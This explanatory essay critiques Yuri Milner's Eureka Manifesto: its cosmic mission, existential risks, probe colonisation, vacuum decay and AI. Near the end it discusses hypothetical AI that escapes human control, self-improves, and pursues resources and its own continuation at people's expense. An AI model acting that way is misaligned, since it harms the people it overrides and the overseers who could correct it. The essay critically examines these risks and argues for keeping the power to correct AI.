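# Yuri Milner's Eureka Manifesto on science, AI and humanity's future

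## Who is Yuri Milner, and what mission does his manifesto propose?

Yuri Milner's *Eureka Manifesto: The Mission for Our Civilization* (2021) is a book of about 100 pages, free to read online. Milner argues that humanity needs one common goal, to explore and understand the Universe, and that without such a goal civilization cannot thrive and will probably not survive. The five short chapters move from the need for a mission to a plan of action. The book also has a preface on Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, a postscript on Milner's own family, and an appendix of six brief essays, most of them about cosmology and space.

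### From physics to investing

Milner's mother was working on a smallpox vaccine in a Soviet laboratory when she heard that Yuri Gagarin had become the first human in space, and she named her son after him. Milner graduated in theoretical physics from Moscow State University in 1985 and worked on quantum field theory, the framework physicists use to describe particles and forces. He writes that he gave it up because he "did not have what it takes to make scientific breakthroughs". He says he spent ten years as a particle physicist, which must include his student days, since the fact sheet *DST Global, Yuri Milner and Russia* on his website places him at the Wharton School of Business in the United States by 1990.

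After three years at the World Bank, Milner returned to Russia and went into the internet business. His official Breakthrough Prize biography, *Yuri Milner*, credits him with founding Mail.ru Group in 1999, while reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) wrote that he took over a struggling Mail.ru in 2001. In 2009 he founded the investment company DST Global. That year his firm paid $200 million for 1.96 percent of Facebook (Time, 2013). The price valued Facebook at $10 billion, and Milner asked for neither a board seat nor a vote (Fortune, 2012).

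In 2017 the consortium and its media partners traced some of the money to the Russian state. ICIJ's *Kremlin-owned Firms Linked to Major Investments in Twitter and Facebook* describes two routes. VTB, a state-controlled bank, put at least $191 million into an investment vehicle that financed nearly half of DST Global's stake in Twitter. A subsidiary of the state energy company Gazprom lent money to an offshore firm that invested alongside DST Global in Facebook. The reporters found no sign that the Kremlin gained influence over either company. Milner replied that he had invested on business merits alone and had not known of any link to Gazprom. His website cites a 2018 report by the accountants KPMG, commissioned by Gazprom, that rejects the Gazprom connection.

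Milner has held Israeli citizenship since 1999 and moved his family to California in 2014. He finished renouncing his Russian citizenship in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as Gordon reported in *A Russian tech billionaire says he gave up his citizenship* (2022).

### The argument

Milner begins by imagining alien observers who study Earth. They would see a species that does remarkable things in groups but makes little sense as a whole. It has abundant resources, yet it plays zero-sum games, in which one side gains only what another loses, and it neglects long-term risks. Milner rejects the usual explanation, human nature, because businesses, religions, cities and nations coordinate thousands or millions of people, and the most successful of them know what they are trying to achieve. Doctors Without Borders, Google and NASA all have missions, as does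 the New York Bakery Co., which wants to make "soft, chewy, generous bagels with bite", but human civilization as a whole does not have one.

Milner's sample is weak because he finds a mission in each successful organization he lists but does not look at the failures, many of which surely had missions too. He also allows that a mission need not be explicit, which makes it hard to imagine a successful organization without one. He grants that technological progress already "has a clear trajectory", although nobody set a common goal for it.

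Milner looks for a goal for everyone in what he calls the Universal Story, the history of the cosmos from the Big Bang through life and mind to science. The Story advances by "phase transitions", a physics term for changes of state, such as water freezing, which Milner stretches to cover any leap in complexity. From the first cells onward, each leap also brings better "models", his word for any inner representation that lets a cell, a brain or a culture predict its surroundings.

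| Phase transition | What happens | What the models cover |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Hot plasma cools, matter holds together and light travels freely | No models yet |
| First cells | Self-copying molecules inside bubbles start to react to conditions around them | A few drops of water |
| Complex cells, later brains | One cell gets inside another and joins forces with it; some descendants evolve nervous systems | A wider slice of the world, with models that a brain can update |
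| Communication | Animals share what they know; humans add language and writing | Knowledge from whole continents and many generations |
| Science | Thinkers put models into mathematics, test them and throw out the bad ones | The quark to the quasar, and back to the Big Bang |

Artificial intelligence, in Milner's view, may be the next entry.

Much the same process drives the improvement in every row after the first. A cell with a slightly better model tends to pass it on through its genes. A brain selects whichever model predicts best, and Galileo and his peers did the same deliberately and in public. Science then speeds up because theory and instruments improve each other. Milner gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, whose work on electromagnetism grew out of the practical problem of sending telegraph messages across the Atlantic. Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves, Heinrich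 Hertz detected them some twenty years later, and radio telescopes eventually picked up the afterglow of the early Universe.

Milner's account works well as popular history, and the selection of better models does run through it. However, it stretches the word "model" somewhat. A bacterium that swims toward sugar has a mechanism suited to its surroundings but no idea of sugar, whereas a physicist has a theory, can explain why it works and can worry that it is wrong. Milner sees the difference (humans, he writes, "know that we know"), but his line from the first cell to modern science depends on treating the mechanism and the theory as the same kind of thing. He also calls each leap a "phase transition", which doesn't explain how it happened.

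Milner describes humans as the part of the Universe that knows itself. They are tiny and nowhere near the center of things, he argues, but they matter because they can find out where they are. The Mission he proposes is to "Explore and Understand our Universe". He concludes that the Universal Story has sent humanity this message, and that it was already present in the first cell. Exploring means reaching as far as eyes and instruments allow, outward through space and time and down into matter. Understanding covers mathematics, physics, life and the mind. Milner writes that, unlike every other mission, this one is "not invented but discovered, like a law of nature".

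Milner credits much of this to other writers. As a boy he read *Intelligent Life in the Universe* by the astronomers Iosif Shklovsky and Carl Sagan, and he opens the chapter on the Mission with a line of Sagan's about people as the cosmos's way of knowing itself. For the phase transitions he cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's *A Many-Colored Glass*, and he also uses Dyson's work on how long thought could continue in a dying Universe. He takes the idea that earlier societies nearly achieved a scientific revolution and then lost it from *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch, however, holds that science aims at explanation and that successful prediction is not enough, while Milner judges models mostly by how well they predict.

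The plan of action has five points:

- **Money.** Governments and others should invest more in fundamental science and space exploration, with priority for basic research.
- **AI.** Developers should direct more AI research toward fundamental science.
- **Heroes.** Society should celebrate scientists, past and present, so that young people want to follow them. Milner's own Breakthrough Prize, a set of annual $3 million awards, is an attempt at this.
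- **Education and art.** Schools should teach the Universal Story as a single subject that contains all the others, including history and the humanities, and artists should tell it to adults who no longer follow science.
- **A new Enlightenment.** Everyone, scientist or not, should help to build a culture that values knowledge, rational argument and critical thinking.

Milner does not specify a sum, date or responsible body for any of these. He writes that funding should match "the true importance of science", but readers who rate that importance differently will arrive at very different budgets.

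### From a history to a duty

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, complained that writers on morals slide from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually put his point as the claim that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anyone should do. Milner's argument appears to make this slide, moving from facts about cells, brains and telescopes to a task. His own organizations describe the link as a logical one. The Breakthrough Prize's page *Yuri Milner's Eureka Manifesto* uses the verb "implies", and the page of the same title from Breakthrough Initiatives, his space science programs, uses "entails". None of the book's 25 endnotes cites a work of moral philosophy.

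The argument needs a further premise, perhaps that people should continue whatever process produced them. But evolution also produced parasites, and nobody takes those as guidance. It is also unclear that the message in the first cell concerns knowledge. In Milner's account, molecules first began copying themselves, and modeling came later, helping cells absorb nutrients and avoid hazards. An instruction drawn from that history would more naturally be to reproduce. The comparison with a law of nature also fails, because nobody can disobey gravity, whereas Milner devotes his longest chapter to the danger that people will neglect the Mission.

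A more promising premise is that understanding is good in itself. Milner plainly believes this, writing that science is the only way to tell the Universal Story and "needs no other justification". With that premise, the argument belongs to a respectable tradition going back to Aristotle, who held that the human good lies in exercising reason, the capacity that sets humans apart. But the argument then depends entirely on the premise, and fourteen billion years of cosmic history only illustrate it. People who value knowledge generally value other things too, such as kindness, justice or the worship of God, and nothing in the Universal Story shows that these matter less.

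Milner argues that science is the only reliable method people have found for predicting the future and gaining some control over nature, so a civilization that lets it stall will eventually end. Anyone who wants anything to last therefore has a reason to support science, whatever else they care about. Hume's objection that facts alone can't tell us what we ought to do doesn't apply here, because the "ought" comes from what people already want.

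The argument from survival supports a great deal of science, but it supports the Mission less well because it makes survival the common goal and science the means. A government that accepted it would fund vaccines and asteroid surveys before the study of distant quasars. Milner answers that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will prove useful. Newton and Leibniz did not invent calculus with Moon landings in mind, and Einstein did not foresee that general relativity would make GPS possible. Milner is right about that, and it justifies funding curiosity-driven research in many fields, but it does not show that such research should come first.

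### Shared purpose and conflict

The claim that people squabble because they have no common purpose could just as easily be reversed, since groups with opposed interests and little trust in each other cannot agree on a purpose. Milner credits nations, religions and mass movements, among others, with coordinating large numbers of people, but these groups have also fought a great many wars. In many conflicts, each side has a mission that requires the other to lose. Organizations can also hold people to a mission in ways that civilization cannot, because they can choose their members, pay them and dismiss them.

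Some of the history in Milner's book weakens his argument. In Florence in 1497, followers of the preacher Savonarola burned books on a public bonfire. In Germany, the Nazis attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish science". Both movements had a shared purpose and attacked free inquiry in its name. Gagarin's flight, the emotional center of the book, came out of a race between two hostile superpowers. So did the Moon landing, which Milner himself describes as a response to Gagarin's challenge.

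Milner returned to this theme in interviews for a 2022 profile in the South China Morning Post, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. He said the war had made the purpose of his projects clearer. He said the discovery of life elsewhere could be "the unifying moment for our civilisation", and that if there is a civilization a million or a billion years ahead of ours, he was "very confident that it came together as one". No one has found such a civilization, so his belief can't be checked. Russia and Ukraine went to war even though both had inherited parts of the Soviet space program that launched Gagarin.

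An explicit common goal can still help people coordinate when their interests already overlap, as they would if a large asteroid were approaching Earth. But Milner gives no example of a common goal that came first and resolved a conflict of interests.

### Why humans, if the awakening is inevitable?

Milner writes that the Universe's awakening "is inevitable". He expects islands of complexity like the solar system to keep forming for many billions of years, and evolution to eventually create life, minds and civilizations on some of them. He then asks why, if this will happen anyway, humans shouldn't take it easy and leave the rest to somebody else.

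Part of his answer is that awakenings fail. Phase transitions can reverse, as ice melts, and Milner counts several false starts before the Scientific Revolution. Mathematicians in ancient China and India developed decimal numbers. Scholars in Athens and Egypt advanced geometry and modeled the motions of the planets, and others in Persia, Iraq and Islamic Spain revived Greek ideas and built on them. Each of these beginnings dissolved, sometimes for want of support in the wider culture and sometimes in political turmoil. Had one of them lasted, in the words that Milner quotes from Deutsch, "our species would be exploring the stars by now". Nobody can test that. Milner thinks the danger persists, and he mentions a poll in which nearly 80 percent of respondents believed at least one unscientific idea. (His endnote leads to a YouGov article about conspiracy theories, which is not quite the same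 subject.)

These cases suggest that science depends on a tolerant culture. They answer the objection less well, because other attempts followed the failures, and Florence had Galileo about a century after Savonarola's bonfire. Milner concedes that print and the Internet have now spread scientific ideas so widely that they "could never be lost", and that a hostile society could only slow discovery. A delay of several centuries would be a calamity for the people who lived through it, but it would be very short compared with the many trillions of years that, by Milner's figures, the Universe has left.

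The other, more important part of the answer is that humans may be alone. Milner reasons that if only one advanced civilization has appeared since the Big Bang, the odds of one appearing must be very low, and the next might be many billions of years away. "Inevitable" would then mean "eventually, somewhere", and human failure would leave the universe without an advanced civilization for an immense stretch of time. That removes the outright contradiction but leaves little support for the word "inevitable". Humanity is the only known civilization, and any civilization that asks how common minds are will find at least one example, itself, whether they are common in the cosmos or almost impossible.

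Milner would do better to drop the word. If the awakening is uncertain, human effort may decide whether it continues, which is what he wants his readers to feel. He would also have to give up his language of destiny, which runs through to the last page of the postscript. He also covers the opposite case, a galaxy with many civilizations. None is safe from extinction, so the more there are, the better the odds that one will carry the Mission on. The end of humanity would still be what Milner calls "a terrible loss" in that case, but mainly for humanity itself.

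## What does the manifesto say about humanity's survival and its future in space?

Milner's longest chapter begins with what he calls the costs of failure, many of which are ways humanity could die out. His remedy for nearly all of them is to learn more science and spread into space. Two essays in his appendix continue the story to the end of the Universe.

| Threat | Timescale Milner gives | His remedy |
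|---|---|---|
| Global war, bioterrorism, climate change | Already here | A shared purpose |
| Impact like the one at Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908 | About every 200 years | Push the object off course |
| Impact by an object over 10 kilometers across | Extremely unlikely | The same |
| Colliding planets, a nearby supernova, a passing black hole | None | Settle more distant worlds |
| Sun strips Earth of its water | 1 to 2 billion years | Move the planets outward, or leave |
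| Sun swells toward Earth and Mars | About 5 billion years | The same |
| Vacuum decay, a change in empty space that destroys all matter | Perhaps under 1 in 10 billion a year | Split into civilizations that drift far apart |
| Heat death, when no usable energy is left | Thought ends after about 10<sup>50</sup> years | None |

The Tunguska object was about 100 meters long and flattened 800 square miles of forest. Milner thinks engineers may already be able to deflect a similar object, because spacecraft have landed on a comet and an asteroid. In 2022, a year after his book came out, NASA crashed its DART probe into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

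In the same passage Milner quotes Stephen Hawking, who expected a disaster to Earth to become "a near certainty in the next thousand or ten thousand years". Hawking was talking about nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses. Asteroids can't account for odds that high. A 95 percent chance over 10,000 years is about 1 in 3,300 a year, and at that rate humans would have met some 90 such disasters in the 300,000 years they have existed. Hawking's warning belongs in the first row of the table. Milner gives the risks in that row a single sentence, and artificial intelligence is not among them.

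### How fast could probes fill the Galaxy?

Milner sees Elon Musk's plan to colonize Mars as only a first step, since a supernova could endanger both Earth and Mars at once. He also wants a "galactic civilization" for its own sake. He compares people today to the ancient Polynesians, who could not stay at home once they knew how many islands there were, and he hopes that new worlds will inspire new kinds of art and ways of living. Robots would go first, because they can withstand higher speeds and harsher conditions and can switch themselves off during the journey.

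These robots would copy themselves, an idea Milner takes from the mathematician John von Neumann. Each would land, mine raw materials and build more robots, which would fly on to other stars. Milner writes that, traveling at no more than 1 percent of the speed of light, they could populate the Milky Way in about half a million years. He attributes the calculation to "some researchers", whom he does not name.

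The claim cannot be right, because a probe at that speed covers 5,000 light years in half a million years, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. Reaching the far edge, roughly 75,000 light years from Earth, would take seven and a half million years even for a probe that never stopped. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* that about 36 doublings turn one settled system into 100 billion, so copying could supply the numbers, but settlement still cannot spread faster than the probes travel.

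Milner may have left out a factor of ten in his estimate. The astronomer Michael Hart's 1975 estimate of 650,000 years assumed that ships travel at 10 percent of light speed and that no time is spent building new ones, according to Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, also assumed 10 percent, but each of their probes would take 500 years to build a factory and another 500 to build each copy. Milner's Starshot project aims for 20 percent, which would get its probes to the far edge of the galaxy in 375,000 years, but they are microchips that could not stop to build anything.

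Most published models give longer times. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated probes that leave home at about the speed of Voyager 1 and swing around stars to reach up to about 1 percent of light speed. They extrapolated from a box of 200,000 stars to about 10 million years for the whole Galaxy. Their figure for probes without slingshots, about 100 million years, has the same fault as Milner's, since at Voyager's speed a probe would cover only 3,000 light years in that time. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues put the upper limit for crossing the Galaxy at 300 million years, however slow the probes, because the fastest-drifting stars would carry their settlements across it in that time.

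Milner's broader point still holds after the correction, because even 300 million years is short compared with the age of the Galaxy and well within the billion years or more that Earth's water should last. However, he leaves out an objection from Carl Sagan, one of his heroes. Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no sensible civilization would build self-copying probes, because copying errors could make them spread like a cancer. Nicholson and Forgan doubt that this worry would stop every civilization, but it is a reason for humans to hesitate.

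### The Great Filter and the neighbors

If one civilization could fill the Galaxy so quickly, it is odd that none appears to have done so. The economist Robin Hanson's explanation is a Great Filter, some step that almost nothing gets past on the way from dead matter to a lasting, spacefaring civilization. Milner lists several candidates. Life may hardly ever start or hardly ever develop complex brains. Most intelligent civilizations may destroy themselves, or some danger from space may be unavoidable.

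The lack of detected signals is weak evidence that humans are alone. Milner quotes the astronomer Jill Tarter, who compares past searches to dipping one glass into the ocean and wondering why it holds no fish. The absence of visitors on Earth is harder to explain, but Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues show that it need not mean humans are alone either. In their model, some planets are unsuitable and settlements eventually die out, which can leave large regions of an inhabited galaxy empty for long periods. Earth may lie in one of these regions, or someone may have settled here so long ago that geology has erased the traces.

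Milner considers the possible Filter one of the best reasons to pursue the Mission. He argues that only science can find out whether it lies behind humanity or ahead, and that if it lies ahead, only science and technology offer a chance of avoiding it. But a Filter ahead of humanity would have stopped other civilizations at least as advanced as ours, even though they had science too. If those civilizations destroyed themselves, science may have given them the means to do it.

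Finding that simple life had started independently on Mars could also be bad news. The origin of life would then look easier, making it more likely that the Filter lies at a later step, perhaps one that humans have yet to face.

If humans are alone, the Mission depends for now on them. If they have neighbors, Milner thinks those neighbors are probably far older and more advanced, and may be hostile. He notes that on Earth, meetings between civilizations have tended to go badly for the less technological side, and he advises humanity to advance as fast as possible "before we bump into any aliens". But a few centuries of faster progress would hardly matter against a rival millions of years ahead. He also suggests that any civilization able to cross the Galaxy may have discovered the Mission and lost interest in war, but he has no evidence for this, and explorers on Earth have often been conquerors.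 An open letter he signed with Hawking and others, Breakthrough Initiatives' *Now is the time to find out*, is more optimistic and describes the search for life as the ultimate "win-win" endeavor.

Milner writes that astrobiologists now agree that at least primitive life is probably "ubiquitous in the cosmos". His source is a poll at the 2018 Breakthrough Discuss conference, an event run by his own organization. Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues published much better evidence in Nature Astronomy in 2025, in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*. They wrote to 1,176 astrobiologists and received 521 answers. Of these, 86.6 percent agreed that at least basic life probably exists elsewhere, and fewer than 2 percent disagreed. In follow-up surveys, 67.4 percent agreed about complex life and 58.2 percent about intelligent life. Scientists outside the field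 were just as positive about basic life, so enthusiasm among astrobiologists does not explain the result.

The survey supports a weaker claim than Milner's, though. Its question was whether life exists "somewhere in the universe", which would be true if there were a single microbe in any of the trillion or so galaxies Milner mentions. Vickers and colleagues recommend only moderate confidence even in that, because the experts have so little direct evidence. Milner also argues that possible homes for life are as numerous as grains of sand on Earth's beaches, but we can infer little from that until we know the odds of life starting on any one of them.

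### Vacuum decay and Sen's escape route

Physicists usually think of empty space as the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill it, but it may be only a local low point, like a hollow partway down a hill. If so, a tiny region could jump to a lower state and form a bubble. In *Riding Gravity Away from Doomsday* (2015), the physicist Ashoke Sen, whom Milner cites and thanks, writes the energy of a bubble of radius *r* as −*Ar*³ + *Br*². The first term is the energy that the new state releases throughout the bubble, and the second is the energy needed to form its surface. Volume grows faster than surface, so once *r* is larger than *B*/*A* the total is negative and the bubble expands, soon at almost the speed of light. The particles that make up ordinary matter do not exist inside it. Nobody would see the bubble coming, because its first light would arrive along with it.

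Milner admits that nobody knows whether such "death bubbles" are possible, but says theory seems to predict one eventually. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 20 experts how likely it is that the vacuum can decay. Seven answered 10 percent or less, six said 50 percent, often to mean that nobody can know, and seven said between 70 and 95 percent. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, leaves the question open because the answer depends on the exact mass of the top quark. If decay is possible in that theory, the expected wait is far longer than the present age of the Universe, according to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026).

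Milner's ceiling of 1 in 10 billion a year comes from a simpler argument. The Universe has lasted 13.8 billion years, so the yearly risk is probably not much higher than that. Sen's way of living with the risk relies on the accelerating expansion of space, which will eventually carry two distant galaxies so far apart that light from one can never reach the other. No bubble will then be able to swallow both, so a species that had settled in both would have two independent chances of survival.

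If the average wait for a bubble is *T* and there are *n* separate civilizations, the chance that at least one survives for a time *t* is 1 − (1 − e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>. At Milner's ceiling *T* is 10 billion years, which gives:

| Separate civilizations | At least one lasts 10 billion years | At least one lasts 100 billion years | Average time until the last is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
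| 1 | 37% | 0.005% | 10 billion years |
| 2 | 60% | 0.009% | 15 billion years |
| 10 | 99% | 0.045% | 29 billion years |

Ten civilizations look almost safe for 10 billion years, but after 100 billion years all of them would almost certainly be gone. To survive longer, they would have to keep founding new ones. Sen calculates that their number would need to grow eightfold every 10 billion years, as the Universe doubles in width, height and depth. They would eventually run out of matter, so Milner is right to call the escape temporary.

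The table also assumes that the civilizations are already out of each other's reach, but getting that far apart takes time. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (Kashyap, Mondal and colleagues, 2015), which Sen co-wrote and Milner cites, studies pairs that start closer together. It puts the minimum starting distance at about 5 million light years, because gravity keeps anything nearer from drifting apart. From there, expansion would take roughly 140 billion years to carry the pair beyond each other's horizon. At Milner's ceiling, a bubble would almost certainly arrive first. Faster ships could let the pair start farther apart, as Milner suggests, but a trip of 10 billion light years takes at least 10 billion years.

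Kashyap and colleagues conclude that spreading out gains little if the average wait for the danger is below about 17 billion years. At 170 billion years, a second civilization adds about 20 percent to life expectancy, and it adds nearly the full 50 percent only above 1.7 trillion years. If the wait is longer than the stars will last, they suggest addressing the death of the stars first. Sen's plan therefore works best when the danger is fairly remote.

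The same paper raises this upper limit on the risk. A bubble can reach Earth from any point in the region whose light has had time to arrive, and that region keeps growing. The risk today is therefore higher than its past average, and it will eventually rise about fifteenfold. The age of the Universe rules out only a yearly risk above about 1 in 3.7 billion today and about 1 in 250 million in the far future. The true risk may be tiny or zero.

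Sen's plan fits poorly with the rest of the manifesto. Milner wants one civilization with one Mission, but the plan would permanently divide it into daughter civilizations, which would be safe from each other's bubbles because they could never exchange another message.

### Thinking in a dying universe

If no bubble comes, Milner expects the stars to burn out and giant black holes to swallow their remains within about 10<sup>30</sup> years. Energy never disappears, but more and more of it will turn into waste heat, which cannot power anything, including thought.

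In 1979 Freeman Dyson calculated that a finite store of energy could support an infinite amount of thinking. A colder mind can think with less energy, although it thinks more slowly. If each new thought uses half as much energy as the one before, an endless series of thoughts uses only twice as much as the first. The mind must also pause now and then to radiate away the heat it has produced.

The plan requires the surroundings to keep getting colder. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the Universe is accelerating. In such a universe the cosmic horizon gives off a very faint heat, which stops space from cooling below a temperature slightly above absolute zero. The energy needed for each thought then stops falling, and the pauses no longer remove enough heat. Milner reports an estimate by the physicist Brian Greene that any mind would burn up in its own waste heat after about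 10<sup>50</sup> years. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that eternal life is implausible in any universe, accelerating or not.

Milner accepts the limit calmly because 10<sup>50</sup> years should be enough "to reach a very deep level of understanding". But he never considers this limit alongside his essay on death bubbles, which vacuum decay would create. For thought to have a fair chance of lasting 10<sup>50</sup> years, the yearly risk of vacuum decay must be around 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> or less, which is 10<sup>40</sup> times lower than the upper limit he gives. Until physicists know the real rate, nobody can say whether thought would reach the 10<sup>50</sup>-year limit before vacuum decay ended it.

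### Does more science make people safer?

Milner's argument that the Mission will help humanity survive works well for natural threats. Deflecting an asteroid requires astronomy and rockets, and outliving the Sun would require far better technology than exists today. But these dangers are rare or distant. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about 1 in 6. He put the risk from all natural causes at only about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of the rest came from human activity, led by artificial intelligence at 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. In a 2024 update he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons had risen. These are one careful person's judgments, and other experts give very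 different numbers. But even if Ord's estimate for technology is ten times too high, the technologies that science makes possible are still far more dangerous this century than nature.

Milner replies that science remains "our only hope" of solving such problems. He has a point, because stopping research would leave many of today's dangers in place and give up the chance of better defenses. Nuclear warheads would still exist, as would the knowledge needed to make a bioweapon, but work on vaccines would end.

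His reply shows that science should continue, but he also wants it to accelerate, which is harder to justify on grounds of safety. Suppose humanity took an extra century over its riskiest research and used the time to cut Ord's 1 in 6 risk by one percentage point. By Ord's figures, the extra century of exposure to asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards would add about a hundredth as much risk as the delay removed. Whether a delay would make humanity that much safer is uncertain, but the natural threats on Milner's list are no reason to hurry.

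Exploration may also create dangers. Stone and colleagues also asked their 20 physicists whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay, if the vacuum can decay at all. Eleven said there was no chance, several of them because the hot early Universe would already have triggered it. Five put the chance at 90 percent or more. Respondents suggested particle accelerators as big as the Sun or artificial black holes as possible triggers. Stone and colleagues stress that this has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned laboratories. If the five are right, Milner's advice to have as many civilizations as possible could backfire, because any one of them could destroy all the others within its reach.

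Research that protects people therefore needs to stay ahead of research that endangers them. The Mission provides no basis for choosing between them, because developing a vaccine and finding out how to make a virus deadlier both count as understanding life.

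## What does the manifesto say about artificial intelligence?

Milner was making public forecasts about artificial intelligence more than ten years before he wrote the book. In December 2010 he told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that within ten years, people who asked a question on a social network would not know whether a person or a computer had answered (AFP, *Artificial intelligence to transform web*, 2010). This happened in October 2020, when, according to MIT Technology Review, a program built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 answered questions on Reddit for a week before anyone exposed it.

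At a conference in Yalta in 2011, Milner predicted a "global brain", a network of people and machines whose intelligence would not belong to any single person or computer. He later told CNBC viewers that AI was an opportunity and not a threat. Popular Science's *Yuri Milner's Most Astounding Predictions* contrasts this remark with the views of Stephen Hawking, his partner in the search for alien signals, who had warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

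Elon Musk was giving similar warnings, and Milner explained why he disagreed at a technology conference in September 2015. He said brains and computers were converging, in that they worked ever more closely together. A million people feed information to Google, and its servers analyze it and send the results back to human brains. In chess, computers had been beating people since the 1990s, but a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. "A human brain plus computer is better than just computers," he said, according to Carson's report, *Billionaire investor Yuri Milner says human brains work better with computers*.

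Chess was an unlucky example of the partnership Milner described. Teams of humans and programs did beat strong programs in the mid-2000s, but programs have improved so much since then that a human partner now adds little. The partnership may be a stage that ends once human help no longer improves the machine's results.

By 2021 Milner took that possibility seriously. He writes in the book that human intelligence, "even networked together", may soon no longer be the highest on Earth. The book still includes the global brain, as a "global human-silicon system", but only as one of several possible futures.

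### Silicon minds

Telescopes and earlier computers helped people test and refine their models of the world. Milner argues that AI may create the models itself. It could keep improving its own ability to make predictions, collect data and run experiments, and would then be doing science. He thinks this could be the next phase transition in the Universal Story.

Milner expects people to fall behind AI gradually. They already cannot always tell how a machine-learning system found its answer. Later they may lack the "mental architecture" to understand the answer, and eventually they may not understand even the question.

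Milner accepts this calmly. For the Mission, he writes, it matters that some intelligence advances, but much less which one does. If the discoveries of the future come from "the silicon minds we birth into the world", then "our destiny will still be fulfilled". The explorers might be machines that carry uploaded human minds, computers the size of planets, or something nobody has yet imagined. But he wants people to steer AI toward the Mission "now, while we still have control over it", and he looks mainly to the technologists who build it to do so.

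The phrase "while we still have control" implies that people could lose control, but Milner does not discuss what would happen then, and he leaves AI off his list of threats. He also offers no method for keeping control. Choosing what an AI works on would not ensure control, because a laboratory could devote a system entirely to physics and still be unable to predict or stop what it does.

Many specialists fear the self-improvement that Milner welcomes. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

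For the date when AI might take over, Milner cites a survey of machine-learning researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The respondents were also asked how machines better than people at every task would affect humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Milner does not mention this figure, though he devotes a whole essay to vacuum decay. Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12 percent wanted less. Few of them were alarmists. Their median estimate for the chance of an extremely good outcome was 20 percent, and most thought that work on aligning advanced AI's goals with human ones was, for the time being, less valuable than other work in the field.

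Milner's investment firm, DST Global, has since invested in work on controlling AI. It helped fund a $1 billion round for Safe Superintelligence, according to Decrypt's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever's Safe AI Startup Raises $1 Billion*. The company, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, says that its only product will be a safe superintelligence. The French developer Mistral AI named DST Global as an existing investor when it announced a €1.7 billion round in September 2025. NeuronFeed's *DST Global* lists a May 2026 investment in Anthropic, though this is weaker evidence because it is an investor directory entry. DST Global invests for profit, so these investments are little evidence of whether Milner has changed his mind.

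### Would a curious machine look after people?

Milner assumes that a mind devoted to exploring and understanding would make a good successor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gives a reason to doubt this. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could therefore pursue the goal of understanding the whole Universe without giving any weight to whether anyone was alive in it.

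Such a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. Bostrom also argued that agents with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things as means to those goals, including more resources and their own continued existence. Science can use almost unlimited resources, since a larger telescope, accelerator or computer can nearly always reveal something more. One of Milner's possible explorers is a computer the size of a planet, and the material to build it might come from an inhabited planet.

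The thesis is that such a machine is possible, which leaves open how likely it is. An AI might remain a tool that works on the problems people give it and has no final goal of its own. Or a mind that understood everything might also understand ethics and behave accordingly, which is similar to what Milner hopes of advanced aliens. Bostrom answers that an agent can know what is right and still have no desire to do it.

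Musk and the blogger Scott Alexander debated a very similar idea in 2023. Musk had just founded xAI, whose stated aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. Unlike Milner, he presented this aim as a safety measure. He argued that a maximally curious AI would favor humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because the programmers would have to decide whose morality to use and the result might turn into its opposite.

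Alexander liked the spirit of the plan but made two objections in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. First, it would not work, because developers do not know how to give an AI exactly the goal they choose, including curiosity. Second, it would be bad even if it worked, because an AI's curiosity about people need not help them, just as scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies.

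The second objection also applies to Milner. He calls life and civilization "among the wonders of the cosmos" and makes studying them part of the Mission, so an AI that adopted the Mission would have a reason to keep some people alive. But it might need only a few, in conditions that suited its experiments, and once it had learned all it could, a good record of them might be enough. The goal to "Explore and Understand our Universe" does not include people's welfare, which it would need to include to protect them.

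Musk could reply that every alternative has problems too, and he is right that people haven't agreed on whose values an AI should follow. That disagreement is a reason to keep the power to correct an AI, and it hardly supports giving the AI a goal that leaves out human welfare.

### Does the Mission need people?

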